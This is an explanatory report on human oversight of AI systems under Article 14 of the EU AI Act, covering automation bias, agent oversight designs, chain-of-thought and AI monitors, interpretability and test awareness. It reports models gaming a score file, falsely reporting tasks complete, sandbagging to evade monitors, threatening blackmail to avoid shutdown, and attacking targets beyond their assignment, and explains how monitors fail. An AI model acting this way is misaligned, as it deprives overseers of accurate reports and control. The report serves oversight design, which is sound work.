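*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a randomised trial of one way to help people catch language-model errors. In the trial, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher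 than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because the trial tested the two cues together, it cannot show which one helped. The traffic light came from three other language models, whose reliability as checkers would need to be assessed separately.

This research has largely not tested the effect of adding a second reviewer. In the best case, the two reviewers make their errors independently. If each catches 70% of faults, at least one of them will then catch 91 of the 100, or 64 if each catches 40%. The review takes about 667 hours with two people, and if either person's objection counts, false alarms rise from 495 to about 965. Requiring both to agree would cut false alarms to about 25, but they would catch only 49 faults even if each catches 70%.

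These figures are optimistic because reviewers who read the same convincing text tend to miss the same faults. Having the second reviewer examine only the 565 outputs that the first flagged takes less time, about 19 hours. This can remove many false alarms but cannot recover any of the 30 faults the first reviewer missed.

Organisations can also give people and AI separate parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that tested this. The combination did slightly better than either alone (g = 0.22), but the difference could be due to chance. In the Joint Research Centre's interviews, the professionals were happier to use AI for analysing data than for judging an applicant's softer qualities. Based on that experiment, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends more broadly that organisations monitor outcomes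 and show decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

### From single-purpose tools to general-purpose models

Trials have found that trained professionals also tend to follow wrong advice from language models. The detection rates, however, do not carry over to general-purpose models, which perform thousands of tasks. *EduPanel* shows that the rates can vary greatly even within a single task, depending on the size of the error. A recruiter who catches 70% of unjustified rankings may catch far fewer omissions from a summary that the same model wrote.

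*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* points out that, unlike older tools, language models give advice with fluent explanations and across many fields. The range of fields may matter more, because a radiologist who uses a mammography tool is an expert in mammograms, while people often ask a chatbot about subjects they know little about. The meta-analysis suggests that people are worst at deciding when to trust the AI on such subjects.

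In the meta-analysis, combinations of people and AI did relatively better when the task was to create something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19), than when it was to choose between fixed options (g = −0.27). The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, though the positive figure was not significantly different from zero. Much of the work people give to language models involves creating something. This helps the overseer, who can improve a draft sentence by sentence instead of only accepting or rejecting it, as with a score.

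Most randomised trials of medical language models have also used written cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) points out that few have tested advice given while a doctor is still questioning the patient. During a consultation, a doctor has less time to check a suggestion but can test it by asking the patient another question.

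A software company therefore cannot rely on a published detection rate to show that its recruitment tool permits effective oversight. It needs to test recruiters on its own product, using the kinds of errors the model makes, and repeat the test when the laboratory replaces the model. If the new model makes fewer errors, the old result may overstate the share of errors that recruiters catch, because recruiters who rarely see an error may stop looking for them.

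## Oversight of agents that act over many steps

In most experiments on automation bias, the reviewer has a finished output and can reject it before it does any harm. People have fewer such chances with an AI agent, because many of its steps take effect before anyone has looked at them. Article 14 still applies to high-risk agents as it does to other high-risk systems.

### What changes when a model acts

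*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes an agent's work as a path, a sequence of steps in which a language model chooses each step based on the earlier ones. A path can have a handful of steps or thousands, and the same agent may take a different path each time it does the same task. Testing an agent before release can therefore cover only some of its possible paths.

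Harm often comes from a combination of steps. Reading a customer database is routine, and so is emailing someone outside the company. An agent that does both may have leaked the data, but a reviewer who sees only the email may not know that the agent read the database first.

Oversight is harder when agents interact. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of a bank that must keep confidential information about deals from its traders. If its advisory agent reads such information and then passes a task to its trading agent, the exchange can breach this information barrier even though each agent stayed within its permissions. Only someone who can see both agents' records could detect the breach.

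Harm can also build up from decisions that each seem reasonable. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that handles correspondence for the head of a research group. The agent has a good reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week it mostly turns away students who need supervision, because their requests tend to arrive at short notice. The head of the group would object to this pattern but couldn't see it from any single refusal.

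*Regulating AI Agents* describes a case in which small mistakes added up. Anthropic had its Claude model run an office vending machine for a month. The agent sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to employees who asked for them, and lost money. A later version, with better models and a second agent supervising the first as "CEO", did much better in Anthropic's offices. But adding a supervising agent had not made the system reliable. At the Wall Street Journal, the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console.

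### Whether Article 14 fits agents

*Regulating AI Agents* argues that Article 14(4) presupposes control that is hard to establish over agents. The provision assumes that people can follow what a system is doing in real time and can halt or reverse its actions. But some agents work faster than anyone can read, and some of their actions have permanent effects. Close supervision also costs money and removes much of the reason for using an agent.

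This is a strong argument about the practical difficulty, but it doesn't show that Article 14 requires the impossible. Providers must enable the abilities in paragraph 4 only "as appropriate and proportionate". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith et al., 2026) concludes that the provider's risk assessment determines when a person must be able to intervene. If an irreversible action would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, reviewing it afterwards is not enough, and the provider needs a way for people to intervene in time, such as a confirmation prompt. On this reading, the provider may have to make the agent wait before paying, but doesn't have to make the payment reversible.

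Nannini and colleagues also argue that providers must treat evasion of oversight as a compliance risk. A language model's training data contain many examples of people and organisations avoiding supervision, and the model may reproduce that behaviour. Developers may also have trained it by reinforcement learning in a setting where evading people or automated graders earned a reward. In either case, an agent might evade oversight even when its instructions forbid it, so the provider needs constraints outside the model.

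The risk matters even if a particular model has never evaded oversight. A software company that builds an agent on a laboratory's model usually doesn't know which behaviour the laboratory rewarded, so it can hardly rule out evasion. Nannini and colleagues also cite a study in which deployed agents reported tasks as complete when the system's state showed otherwise. An overseer who relied on the agents' reports would have missed this.

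Kaptein and colleagues argue against sending every action to a human reviewer, which they write satisfies the letter of Article 14 "while defeating its purpose". A company's agents can generate more requests than its staff can meaningfully review, and a reviewer under time pressure may approve them without thinking. The agent's earlier steps may also already contain a violation by the time a request arrives. But a design that reduces reviewers to routine clicking fails the letter of Article 14 too, because Article 14(1) requires a design that people can oversee "effectively".

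An agent may change during use by accumulating memories or finding new ways to combine its tools, and the provider may then be unable to tell whether its behaviour is still within the limits of the original assessment. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable changes in behaviour cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. The suggested remedy is for providers to regularly save a record of the agent's tools, memory and rules so that they can trace later changes. Providers have time to adopt it because the requirements do not apply before December 2027.

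### How people supervise a coding agent

The most detailed usage data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. Article 14 does not normally apply to coding agents, because programming is not in itself a high-risk use, but their users also have to choose between approving each step and monitoring the agent as it works. Anthropic measured its own product and has a commercial interest in the results.

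Claude Code originally asked for approval by default before every command and file change, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. A careful reviewer would accept even more if nearly all the proposed actions were harmless, so that figure does not prove carelessness. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that frequent requests cause "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention.

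Many users stop approving individual steps as they gain experience. According to Resilient Cyber, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent proceed without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share exceeds 40%. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) interprets this as a gradual build-up of trust, but adds that some users may simply be adjusting the default settings to their preferences as they get to know the product.

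Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users interrupt the agent more often when something seems unusual. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the increase as modest. In Baum and Laux's terms, these users have replaced a gate with a switch. The number of interruptions does not show how often they missed a problem.

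*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes an experiment in which Anthropic tested whether 1,053 paid professional testers would refuse a dangerous request from a coding agent. During a coding session, Anthropic replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic's "auto mode", in which software decides which actions to block, caught 89%.

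The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the test was about, and they were not working on their own projects. Developers might look more carefully at a command that could delete their own work. But even if they caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve almost 60% of the dangerous commands.

The software developer and blogger Simon Willison accepts that constant approval requests do not keep people safe. But Willison (2026) points out that Anthropic's auto mode would still have missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an earlier outside test, found that auto mode missed more than Anthropic had reported. The next section examines automated monitors like auto mode.

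Auto mode became the default for most Claude Code plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that the agent now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. In a passage quoted in jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy anthropic*, the company has also argued that rules requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic would benefit from lighter rules, but its argument is consistent with the evidence on automation bias. The argument is not an objection to Article 14, which contains no general rule requiring people to approve every action.

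### Limits set before the run

An organisation can decide before an agent starts which tools, data and accounts it may use. Nannini and colleagues give the example of an agent that summarises emails. It needs to read the inbox but not to send or delete messages, so the interface should offer it only the reading function. An instruction such as "do not delete files" is a much weaker safeguard, because the model may misinterpret it or someone may override it through prompt injection (hiding instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads).

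Nannini and colleagues report that the Spanish data protection authority adopted a test called the "rule of 2" in February 2026. Under this rule, an agent should have human oversight if it processes untrusted input, accesses sensitive data and takes autonomous action that affects people. A recruitment agent that reads applications from strangers, handles their personal data and sends rejections does all three. The retailer could let it draft the rejections but have a recruiter send them.

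Fixed permissions cannot prevent every harmful combination of tools. An agent that needs both a database and an email account for its work can use them together to leak data. Kaptein and colleagues add that an agent able to write and run code might create its own way to send email and bypass the controlled one.

Limits of this kind fit Article 14(3), which lets providers build oversight measures into a system. They reduce how much people have to watch, but on their own they would not satisfy Article 14(1), because nobody is overseeing the agent while it works.

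### Approval only for listed actions

Another method is to list the actions that need a person's approval, such as large payments, deletions and messages to people outside the company. The agent works alone until it reaches a listed action. Software then holds that action and shows it to a reviewer, who approves or rejects it.

Nannini and colleagues propose that, while an action awaits approval, the agent continue with any work that does not depend on it. For example, a recruitment agent could keep reading applications while a recruiter considers one rejection. Because less time is lost, the organisation is under less pressure to shorten the list of actions that need approval.

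One rule that Kaptein and colleagues propose blocks a high-risk agent's external action unless a human approval appears among the agent's earlier steps. Read literally, this rule would let the agent send messages for the rest of the run after a single approval. They recognise that an organisation must decide which actions an approval covers. For messages rejecting applicants, a safer rule would tie each approval to one applicant and one message.

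Of the four methods, requiring a person to approve listed actions fits Article 14 most easily, because the person decides while the system is in use and before the action takes effect. It works only if the list covers the harmful actions and the reviewer can see the steps that led to each approval request.

### Rules for the whole sequence

Kaptein and colleagues want software outside the agent to check each proposed action against everything the agent has already done. It would also keep a shared record of the company's other agents, which could reveal a breach such as the one at the bank. Each rule produces a number from 0 to 1, meant as the probability that the action would violate that rule. The software combines the numbers into a total score:

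v = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Suppose an agent has read data rated 3 out of 5 for sensitivity and proposes to email someone outside the company. The rule on data leaks gives 3/5, or 0.6. If a rule on unusually long runs gives 0.1, the combined score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.64. Depending on thresholds the company sets, the software lets the action proceed, pauses it for a person to decide, or blocks it and ends the task.

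The total also rises with the number of rules. Twenty rules that each give 0.05 produce a total of about 0.64, although none of them indicates a serious concern. The formula treats the rules as independent, so the total can overstate the danger when several rules react to the same fact.

The proposal is conceptual and includes no experimental results. Two of its three authors belong to Kyvvu, a company that is developing such a product. The numbers in that product express severity and are not yet measured probabilities. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could in principle learn to keep each step below the threshold while reaching a forbidden result.

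Such rules can catch a leak that someone reviewing actions one at a time would miss. They count as human oversight only where a person is involved, so the company needs someone competent who receives the paused cases, can see the relevant history and can stop the run if necessary. If the software only reads the logs after each step, it can detect violations but not prevent them.

### Anticipatory oversight

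Baum and colleagues think that reacting to an agent's actions is not enough, because checking each action defeats the purpose of using an agent, and reviewing totals afterwards comes too late to prevent some harms. They propose adding "anticipatory" oversight, in which a person shapes the agent's work before it begins.

The overseer first writes what Baum and colleagues call a normative agenda. This sets out the agent's purposes, what the agent may and may not do, what it should consider when the rules do not settle a case, and when it must hand over to a person. After the agent has worked within the agenda, the overseer examines the whole sequence of actions, revises the agenda and starts the next run. For example, the head of the research group might discover the pattern of refusals after a week and add that the agent must refer to her any second refusal of the same student.

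Writing an agenda before a run looks more like design than the oversight during use that Article 14(1) requires, but a company may use the same agent for years, over thousands of runs, and the overseer inspects and revises its work throughout that period. A stronger objection is that Article 14(4) also requires people to be able to interrupt the system, which an agenda alone does not let them do. Baum and colleagues accept this and treat the conditions for handing over as the link to real-time intervention. Their method therefore fits Article 14 only if those conditions work and someone is available to respond.

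The deployer would be mainly responsible for writing the agenda under Article 26, while the provider would have to build an agent that can follow it, record its actions in a readable form and adopt revisions. Baum and colleagues do not settle whether a deployer that writes an agenda might "substantially modify" the system and so become its provider under Article 25. A provider can reduce that risk by planning for such agendas in its original conformity assessment, because the Act counts only unforeseen changes as substantial modifications.

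The method can also create an illusion of control if a company keeps tidy agendas and inspection records but changes nothing. Baum and colleagues argue that companies should postpone high-risk deployments if current agents cannot meet the conditions for effective oversight, but they do not claim that deploying anyway would necessarily breach Article 14. Their account covers one person supervising one or more agents. It does not cover agents that negotiate with each other or several people sharing oversight, both of which are likely in a large company.

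### Reviewing 2,000 actions a day

Suppose a company's agent takes 2,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. At 30 seconds each, reviewing every action would take 16.7 hours, more than two people's full working days. If software flags 5% of the actions, a reviewer can examine those 100 in 50 minutes. But if the flagged actions include only 8 of the 10 harmful ones, and the reviewer stops 6 of those 8 (75%), 4 harmful actions still get through.

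| Arrangement | Review time per day | Harmful actions stopped | Harmful actions that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of every action, 75% caught | 16.7 hours | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Review of every action, 13.6% caught | 16.7 hours | 1.4 | 8.6 |
| Review of flagged actions, 75% caught | 50 minutes | 6 | 4 |
| Review of flagged actions, all caught | 50 minutes | 8 | 2 |

Reviewing every action stops more harm than reviewing just the flagged ones only if reviewers catch more than 60% of the harmful actions. That is unlikely if they perform like Anthropic's testers, whose catch rate is in the second row. Flagging also raises the share of harmful actions among those reviewed from 0.5% to 8%, which makes careful reading more worthwhile.

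Even a perfect reviewer cannot stop the two harmful actions that the software did not flag. The company could flag more actions, inspect a random sample of the rest, or remove some of the agent's permissions. The best option depends on the harm. Four badly named files a day would be a nuisance that someone can fix later, but four wrongful payments or rejections a day would add up to about 1,000 in a year of 250 working days.

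The calculation also assumes that each harm comes from a single action. If the harm comes from a combination of individually harmless steps, a reviewer with 30 seconds for each step may approve them all.

### What a stop button achieves

*Regulating AI Agents* argues that emergency shutdowns and rollbacks may not always work for agents. A shutdown depends on knowing in advance which events should trigger it, and a rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to. The need to define triggers in advance applies mainly to automatic shutdowns, because a person can press a stop button in a situation that nobody foresaw, provided they notice it.

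If an agent takes 2,000 actions in an eight-hour day and a recruiter needs 12 minutes to notice that something is wrong, the agent takes about 50 more actions before she stops it.

| What the agent has already done | Effect of stopping the agent | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Placed a rejection in a queue | Prevents it only if the queue stops too | Check the queue |
| Sent a rejection | None | Contact the applicant and reopen the application |
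| Deleted a file | None | Restore a backup, if there is one |
| Passed a task to another company's agent | None, unless that agent stops as well | Ask the other company to halt the task |
| Scheduled a program to run overnight | None, unless the stop covers scheduled programs | Find and cancel it |

For an agent, the safe state that Article 14(4) requires has to involve more than stopping the model's text output. The provider should design the stop button to cancel pending actions and scheduled programs, pass the stop command to other agents, and give the overseer a list of completed actions that shows which ones people can still reverse. Delaying outgoing messages also helps. If a recruitment agent holds each message for 15 minutes, a recruiter who notices a problem 12 minutes after it began can still cancel every message written in that time.

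The stop button also has to work without the model's cooperation. An agent may ignore a message telling it to stop, as it may any other instruction. Cutting off its access to accounts and tools is more reliable, as long as it has no other way in. Willison observes that the most advanced models have proved very good at getting through firewalls, and the 2026 incidents covered in a later section show why this matters. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

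A stop button cannot undo a payment that has left the bank or a disclosure of confidential data that a stranger has already read. If an agent can take such actions in a high-risk use, its provider would have difficulty meeting Article 14 with a stop button alone. The provider would usually need to make the agent wait for approval before taking these actions, or withhold the tools that make them possible.

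## Monitoring a model through its reasoning and with other AI systems

When an agent takes thousands of actions a day, a few people can supervise it only if something else picks out the actions they should review. Software can do this by examining the model's outputs, written reasoning or internal activity. AI systems can also help people judge work that is beyond their own skill.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Main weakness |
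|---|---|---|---|
| Automated classifier | A request, an answer or a proposed action | A category or a score for how dangerous it looks | Misses harm that depends on context or differs from its training examples |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | The reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts | A judgement on whether the reasoning reveals misconduct | The model may not write down the reasoning that matters |
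| Another model as monitor | Instructions, reasoning, actions and their results | An alert, often with a priority | May make the same mistakes as other monitors, or as the model it watches |
| Inspection of internal representations | The numbers a model computes as it works | Words or concepts linked to that activity | Gives a partial picture and requires access to the model's internals |
| Debate and critique | Arguments or criticism from AI systems | A person's better-informed judgement | A false argument may be the more persuasive one |

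### Automated classifiers

A classifier is a program that developers train on labelled examples to sort new cases into categories. It usually needs little enough computing power to run on everything a model produces. Depending on the classifier's score for an output, the system lets the output through, blocks it or sends it to a person.

When faults are rare, most flags are false alarms. This is also true of human reviewers, but a classifier can produce far more false alarms. Suppose a model produces a million outputs, of which 100 are harmful, and a classifier catches 95 of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. People would receive about 10,100 flags, of which fewer than 1% would be correct. Developers therefore often add a slower, more careful monitor that examines only the flagged outputs, though it cannot catch the five harmful outputs that the classifier missed.

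Some misconduct is also invisible in the output. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the safety tests of a model released that September, highly destructive actions are usually easy to notice. A deliberately poor answer, however, can look just like an honest mistake. If a model does badly in a test of dangerous abilities, evaluators cannot tell from its answers alone whether it could have done better.

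### Reading the chain of thought

The chain of thought can help in such cases because it may show why the model acted as it did. A person can read it, but at scale another model usually does. Monitorability is the extent to which a monitor can detect misconduct by reading the chain of thought. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) divides this into legibility, meaning a person can follow the text, and coverage, meaning the text contains all the reasoning the model needed.

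*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) argues that monitoring can work even if a model's written reasoning includes irrelevant remarks or leaves out reasoning on harmless tasks. Monitoring fails if the model leaves out dangerous reasoning or writes it in a form that the monitor cannot decode.

Researchers measure monitorability by having a model do a task and then asking a monitor about what the model did. In one type of test, they add a hint to the question and check whether the monitor can tell that the hint changed the answer. In another, the monitor must identify the steps the model took, such as the theorems it used in a proof. In a third, the monitor must predict a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

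*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) explains that a common score for these tests is the product of sensitivity (the share of true cases the monitor catches) and specificity (the share of other cases it correctly clears). A monitor that catches 90% of true cases and clears 80% of the others scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every case scores zero because its specificity is zero.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability

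OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the tests behind this statement, GPT-5.6 Sol acted as the monitor and was shown Astra's reasoning alone, Astra's actions alone, or both.

The monitor did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning when it had only the reasoning to check. OpenAI found that Astra writes less reasoning, and sometimes none, and often leaves out the evidence a monitor needs. Much of the gap closed when Astra wrote more, though not in every test. The monitor did better on Astra when it had only the actions, but OpenAI attributes part of this gain to flaws in the tests. It generally did worse on Astra when it had both the reasoning and the actions.

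OpenAI also measured controllability, a model's ability to shape its chain of thought on request, for instance by writing only in lowercase letters. A model that can do this may also be able to hide its reasoning. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words), Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. A high rate is only a warning sign. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models and found that the relationship between controllability and monitorability varied with the instruction and the test.

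The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also found that, without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve half of the competition mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes. GPT-5.6 Sol could solve half of those that take a person 3.6 minutes. The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, and it did not test whether the model evades monitors. But if the result holds, Astra can do much more reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol without showing it in its chain of thought.

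The cause is disputed. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses "looped" transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times so that the model does more computation before each word. OpenAI is "quite confident" that its architecture does not explain the rise in controllability. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, varied the number of loops in two small open models. In a stress test, doubling the loops from four to eight cut one model's monitorability score on logic questions from 77.9% to 41.8%. Scores also fell on science and engineering questions but changed little on the other five tasks. Looped models were not systematically less monitorable than ordinary ones of similar size or depth. The experiment shows that loops can reduce monitorability, but the models were far smaller than Astra, so it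 does not establish that loops had this effect in Astra.

### Another model as the monitor

A monitor that sees the model's actions as well as its reasoning is much harder to evade. OpenAI uses this kind of monitor for all of Astra's work with tools, both inside the company and for customers. The system works in layers and gives each problem a priority. It alerts the security team immediately to problems with the highest priority.

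OpenAI tested its monitors by instructing Astra to misbehave in secret, and Astra sometimes escaped detection where GPT-5.6 Sol did not. The results depended heavily on what information the monitor had and what kind of misconduct it was meant to detect. When Astra sabotaged simulated company systems, a specialised monitor with access to the full record detected nearly every case. The production system also detected problems, but sometimes assigned them too low a priority to alert the security team.

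Deliberate underperformance was far harder to detect. On a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, models were told to get answers wrong intentionally and avoid detection. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's intentionally wrong answers, but nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The first layer of the production system caught almost none from either model. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not catch covert underperformance reliably.

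An obvious remedy is to add a second monitor, but as with human reviewers, this helps only if the two make different mistakes. Suppose each misses 20% of faults. If their errors are independent, both miss the same fault in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases. If their errors are identical, they still miss 20% together, and the second monitor adds nothing but cost. For a correlation r between their errors, the share that both miss is

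0.04 + 0.16r

Out of 1,000 faults, the two monitors together would miss 40 if their misses were independent, 120 if the correlation between them were 0.5, and 200 if both always missed the same faults. Few buyers of monitoring software could find out what the correlation is.

Two models from the same laboratory, or two that learned from much the same text, may well make mistakes on the same cases. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested panels of three to seven AI judges and found that none of the methods it tried for combining their judgments significantly improved accuracy. The judges assessed arguments about science and technology, so the result may not apply to models that monitor agents. But it is a good reason to measure how much two monitors' mistakes overlap before relying on both. A provider can do this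 by planting faults and counting how many both monitors miss.

### Reading a model's internal representations

Interpretability research tries to find out what a model is computing without relying on what it writes. In July 2026, Anthropic published a new method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (summarised in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models*, 2026). For every word in the model's vocabulary, the J-lens finds the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to say that word later. Researchers can then list the words whose patterns are active at a given moment, even if the model never writes them.

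Anthropic tested whether these patterns affect what the model does. When its Claude model was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answered "8" without mentioning a spider, but the lens showed the pattern for "spider". When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered "6". The pattern was therefore part of the reasoning and not just a by-product.

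The most relevant example for oversight comes from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. While it wrote the false values, the lens showed "manipulation". In a model researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage code, the lens showed "secretly" and "fraud" even on ordinary coding requests.

These cases show what the lens can reveal but not how often it would miss misconduct or raise a false alarm. It can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and the patterns it reads make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Neel Nanda, who leads this kind of research at Google DeepMind, reports that he reproduced the core findings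 on an open model. He expects the lens to be useful mainly for suggesting what an auditor should investigate, with many false positives and some important omissions. The lens can therefore support audits, but it is not yet reliable enough to serve as an alarm for misconduct.

### Helping people judge work beyond their skill

*Confirmation bias* (2025) defines scalable oversight as the search for ways a weaker system can reliably supervise a stronger one. The weaker party may be a person. In one method, debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. The idea is that a judge who could not find the flaw in an argument may recognise it once an opponent points it out.

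Carro and colleagues tested this with 507 human judgements. People without expert knowledge chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technological development, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, still only 7.6 percentage points better than guessing. The starting accuracy was low partly by design, because about half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. Accuracy did not improve when people questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one answer. Combining several people's answers in a weighted vote gave the best result, 65.3%.

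An earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19 found a similar advantage for debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a session with a single AI adviser.

Debate does not work as well when weaker AI models replace the human judge. In Carro's experiments, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% with debate, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. These models were still right more often than the human judges. A method that helps people may therefore not work in a fully automated system.

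Another approach is to give people only the cases where the AI is unsure. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people and an AI system checked 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini model. The AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, while the majority verdict of several people was right 71.3% of the time. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

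Accuracy rose further, to 91.3%, when the AI also gave the human checkers the search results and quotations it had found. Showing them its verdict, explanation and confidence led them to rely on the AI too much. This suggests that a monitor for a recruitment tool should show the recruiter the relevant lines of an application but not its own assessment. The benefit may not last, because the evidence stopped helping once the checkers had gained experience.

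AI-written critiques have had less success in helping people outperform AI alone. Jain and colleagues cite CriticGPT, a model that points out flaws in other models' work. It did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT by itself.

### What happens as the capability gap grows

The people and monitors that oversee a model may fall further behind as models improve. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with games in which one AI model tries to escape oversight and another tries to prevent it. They rated each model's skill in both roles on the Elo scale from chess. An overseer rated G beats an opponent rated H with probability

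p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer that is 400 points behind at a particular game wins about 9% of the time. The same gap in general ability can have a larger or smaller effect, because some games favour the overseer.

Engels and colleagues then calculated the chance of successful oversight when the overseer is 400 points behind in general ability. They allowed for intermediate steps, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks the next. Every step has to succeed, so three steps with a 90% chance each would have an overall chance of 0.9³, or about 73%.

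| Game | What the overseer must do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after hearing both sides | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent through discussion | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

These figures are not forecasts for real systems. The models date from early 2025 or before, many of the hidden faults would have been obvious to a person, and a game about escape is very different from a real escape attempt. The debate game also assumes that the debaters really oppose each other, whereas capable models might cooperate to mislead the judge. The differences between the games are more informative than the figures. In the debate game, judges improved with general ability while debaters did not, but in the code game, extra ability helped the attacker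 more than the overseer. Whether oversight keeps up therefore depends partly on the overseer's task, and people can choose tasks that favour the overseer.

### Why test awareness weakens the evidence

Almost all evidence on how a model behaves comes from tests, and a model that detects a test may behave differently in real use. Repeating the test does not solve this. If a model behaves well in 10,000 independent runs, its true failure rate under those conditions is very probably below 0.03%, but the result is little evidence of how it behaves when it does not detect a test.

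Anthropic examined this with a staged scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The model never blackmailed the executive, but the J-lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When the researchers switched off the patterns linked to being tested, the model threatened blackmail in some runs. The result suggests that some of the model's good behaviour depended on its suspicion that it was being tested, though Nanda considers experiments of this kind less reliable than others in the paper.

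The problem also affects the reassuring results for Astra. OpenAI had the model continue 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and found 34 cases of serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement remained when OpenAI excluded these tasks, but this removes only the tasks where a model wrote down its awareness. OpenAI also identified misbehaviour by judging the chain of thought, so if Astra reveals less in its reasoning, part of the improvement could be undetected misbehaviour.

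Apollo Research tested Astra for three days and found expressions of test awareness in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning-effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions were not substantial evidence either way.

Test awareness can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In the AI Security Institute's simulations, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment, but it often considered that the environment might not be real. If it attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, the tests overstate the danger. However, the institute pointed out that models from other companies had wrongly described real systems as simulated before acting outside their limits.

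### Whether monitoring software can be the overseer

Article 14(1) requires that "natural persons", the legal term for human beings, be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively. A provider therefore cannot name an AI monitor as the overseer, but it can build one in as an oversight measure under Article 14(3), because the monitor can help detect anomalies, which is one of the abilities overseers need.

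What happens after an alert determines whether the monitor supports human oversight or replaces it. Suppose a monitor in the recruitment tool finds a suspicious rejection. If it holds the rejection message and shows the recruiter the application, and she can release or cancel the rejection, she is overseeing the system with the help of software. If it cancels the rejection without notifying anyone, it is a safeguard but not human oversight. The same is true if it approves all the other rejections and the recruiter receives only a weekly total.

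Article 14 allows software to do most of the monitoring, as long as the design still gives people the abilities that Article 14(4) lists. Software caught far more dangerous commands than people did in Anthropic's experiment with coding agents. A provider could therefore object that requiring human oversight defeats the article's purpose of preventing harm, but the requirement does not stop the provider from using the better detector.

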